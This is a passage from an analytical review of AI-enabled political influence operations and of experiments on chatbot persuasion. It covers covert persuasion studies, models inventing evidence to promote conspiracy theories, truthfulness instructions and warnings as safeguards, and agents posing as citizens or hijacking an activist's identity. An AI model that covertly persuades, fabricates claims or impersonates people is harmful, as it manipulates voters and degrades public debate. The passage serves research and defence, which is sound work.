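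The reports can also give a misleading impression of reach. Anthropic tries to stop operations while they are still being built, so many of its cases will have small audiences even if similar operations succeed when left alone. The reports could also overstate reach, because an operation that gets into a newspaper attracts outside investigators and makes a more interesting report. Nobody can tell from nine published cases which effect is larger.

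Refusals probably look less effective in these reports than they are, because the actors who appear in them are mostly the ones who persisted. Someone who asks a model to invent fifty residents and gives up after a refusal has no operation to expose. But AI companies' reports also omit operations that ran entirely on open-weight models, which makes the defences as a whole look more effective than they are. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

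Outside investigations can help. Seven of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with its own work, and two began with outside tips. This doesn't mean that Anthropic misses two operations in nine, since the tips say nothing about operations that everyone missed. A better estimate would compare two lists of operations, one from the company and one from investigators who worked separately:

estimated total = company's cases × outsiders' cases ÷ cases on both lists

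If the company found 30 operations that used its model, outsiders found 20, and 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50. The two lists contain 38 different operations, so about 12 would remain undiscovered. This method, which ecologists also use to count animals, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more likely to be on the other. That assumption would probably fail here, because careless operations are easier for everyone to find and investigators share tips. The true total would then be higher than 50.

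Companies also have interests in what they publish. OpenAI's June report was about Chinese campaigns that criticised data centres, American tariffs and OpenAI itself. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an obvious reason to publicise covert opposition to them, though its evidence may be sound and it acknowledged that the campaigns had taken up a legitimate debate. A resident who complains about electricity prices could now be unfairly suspected of repeating Chinese propaganda, even though OpenAI found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

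The case studies describe some banned propagandists in detail, but don't report how many campaign offices, newsrooms or satirists lost an account by mistake, or how many won an appeal. A company could publish those totals without naming anyone or revealing how it detects operations. Until it does, outsiders can't judge how much its investigations harm legitimate political speech.

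## Experiments on people

A chatbot can change a paid volunteer's opinion considerably in ten minutes, but one that inserts its arguments during everyday use barely changes anyone's opinion. Telling the model to be truthful and warning the user have each weakened AI persuasion in experiments on volunteers. None of these experiments shows that either safeguard would weaken a real campaign, whose targets haven't agreed to listen.

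### How far a conversation moves opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes. On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points compared with a control group. Reading a 200-word message from a model moved opinion by about 7 points.

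Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Asking the model to use facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply asking it to persuade. But the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. In the set-ups that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive.

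Extra training for persuasion made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. An actor who loses access to the leading models may therefore lose little persuasive power.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The AI out-persuaded ordinary volunteers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

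In this study, the AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A deployer could use similar limits as a safeguard on an agent that talks to voters. Most of the effect would remain, though, and the limits would also make an honest campaign's agent answer voters' questions more slowly and in less detail.

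The effects also faded. Among participants who returned five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An operation that wants to affect a vote would do best to hold its conversations shortly before it.

### Ordinary guardrails and an instruction to be truthful

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

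The table shows the results when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory. They also allowed it to invent evidence, except in the test of the truthfulness instruction.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | Supporting claims rated false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
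| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-4o's ordinary guardrails made no detectable difference. Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its persuasive effect by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of conversations with this instruction, the model didn't promote the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it once it began listing accurate facts. When it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than it had been without the instruction.

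The instruction didn't appear to make honest persuasion much less effective. With the instruction, GPT-4o lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued truthfully against a theory, compared with 12.9 points without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is encouraging for fact-checkers, but the experiment didn't test whether the instruction would hinder an honest party that wanted a one-sided leaflet.

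The two-thirds figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers recruited the group for the truthfulness test separately, and its members were about 11 years younger on average than those who talked to ordinary GPT-4o. Age didn't reliably predict how much the chatbot persuaded people, so this difference may not matter. The researchers also added the demand for truth and removed the permission to invent evidence in the same prompt, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

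A more serious limitation of telling a model to be truthful is that it can still produce propaganda by misleading with true statements. Most of GPT-4o's claims for the conspiracy theories were accurate even without that instruction. Belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of ordinary GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims. Claude invented far less than Gemini or Grok but changed beliefs at least as much. The mining company's case for 600 jobs is already true, so an instruction to be truthful would probably weaken it much less than it weakened the case for a faked moon landing.

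The truthfulness instruction was part of the system prompt, so a deployer who wants propaganda would leave it out. GPT-5.2 mostly disregarded the researchers' instructions to mislead, and argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations. This shows that a developer can build such resistance into a capable model, though the other three companies' models lacked it in these tests. All four models are now old, so the ranking may have changed.

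After the first conversation, the researchers told people that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. These corrections worked well, lowering belief below its starting level. But a person who meets a covert agent online may get such a correction weeks later or never.

People were also less willing to spread a theory than to believe it. The researchers asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by about 9 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. When the models argued against a theory, that proportion fell by 24 points on average. The study measured intentions rather than actual posts, but the results suggest that a campaign would struggle to get the people it persuades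 to spread its message for free.

### Warnings and disclosure

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans before they talked to a persuasive chatbot. The warning explained that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may present only one side of an issue. It reduced the chatbot's influence by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers pooled the raw changes. It didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in generative AI.

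In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. Knowing this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. If that holds up, a platform could warn people without finding out what a particular agent is meant to promote, which is usually the hard part.

But a warning can also make people resist the truth. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and this made the corrections 28% less effective. The share of people who fully reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. Those who had read the warning also argued back more, which would be useful against propaganda but here was directed at accurate corrections.

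The wording of a warning probably matters. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that partisan messages did significantly more damage than a message about bias that didn't favour either party, so a general warning may be safer than one that accuses a chatbot of taking sides. Orchinik and Rand haven't yet tested whether their warning also weakens accurate corrections.

Telling people only that a speaker is an AI may make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. People argued less with the supposed AI, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The questions were low-stakes, so the result may not apply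 to a referendum. EU law requires chatbots to tell users that they are AI, but this evidence suggests that telling people about an intent to persuade would protect them better.

A warning can help only if whoever runs the AI displays it. A chatbot company could put one above every political conversation, but the consultancy won't attach one to the forty nurses.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

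In all the experiments so far, people had agreed to a conversation about the topic. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 registered voters in three US states used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users kept the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

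Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have changed about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation about 21. The estimate for the covert argument is uncertain enough that its true effect on votes could be zero.

The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the targeted users never saw a mention. The researchers had also chosen a subject on which few people have firm views.

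The covert message's rarity only partly explains why it had less effect than the open conversation. The estimated effect on users who did get the message was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Timing also explains some of the difference, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for the covert message in the last day, the estimated effect of receiving it was about two-fifths as large as the open conversation's.

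Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but would also be easier to catch.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly turn its own chatbot into a propaganda tool by changing a few instructions. However, the participants knew they were in a study, and Velez and colleagues didn't train the model specifically to persuade. The experiment also didn't test agents that pose as ordinary citizens.

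### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* compared the output of DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia, before and after it began using generative AI. The site produced more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects after the change. In a survey experiment, its AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

The before-and-after comparison is observational, so extra money or staff could also have contributed to the growth. The survey shows that the site published more without losing credibility, at least among people whom researchers had asked to read the articles. It didn't measure how many people would have read them without being asked.

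### Is attention the bottleneck?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about the quantity, quality and personalisation of AI misinformation were overblown. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects predicted hadn't happened. Since then, the evidence that chatbots can persuade has become much stronger. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) accepts this evidence, but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. It cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful saving but hardly a revolutionary one.

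Participants in these studies are paid to pay attention, and they read the whole argument and respond to it, whereas someone scrolling past a post may look at it for two seconds and can't be persuaded by claims they never reach.

Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. Suppose the consultancy's agent messages 100,000 voters and 1% of them hold a full conversation with it. Even with the 21-point effect from the experiment, it would change only about 210 votes. A popular chatbot, which the consultancy doesn't own, could change about 1,000 votes by covertly reaching all 100,000 voters, if the 1-point effect is real.

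The attention argument explains why covert persuasion did so badly in ordinary use, and why so many real operations have found almost no audience. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, infers from the lack of visible effects that laboratory persuasion doesn't carry over to the real world. That seems too strong, because a covert campaign that shifted a close vote by half a point would be very hard to detect. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, says only that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory.

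Schroeder and colleagues, in their paper on malicious AI swarms, argue that swarms endanger democracy by imitating human social behaviour, though they don't regard the outcome as inevitable. A swarm can influence people without getting them to read a long argument. If a resident sees thirty apparent neighbours supporting the mine over two months, their number may matter more than anything they write. Repetition could also make a swarm more persuasive. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* cites the well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, and AI can repeat a claim across many accounts without repeating the wording.

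This view fits the DCWeekly result, since a swarm depends on producing far more material without making it less credible. It also points to a gap in the persuasion experiments, which put one person in front of one chatbot and so can't show what happens when a whole community seems to have changed its mind. But that gap isn't evidence that swarms work, and simulated audiences can't fill it.

For now, the attention argument has better support as an account of mass persuasion. It is weakest where an agent already has someone's attention, as when the MEK-linked agent took over a real activist's identity and talked to his contacts. They had a reason to read every message and no cause to suspect that a machine had written it. Limits on posting volume would do little to protect them, and a truthfulness instruction would not help much either if the main lie was about the sender's identity.
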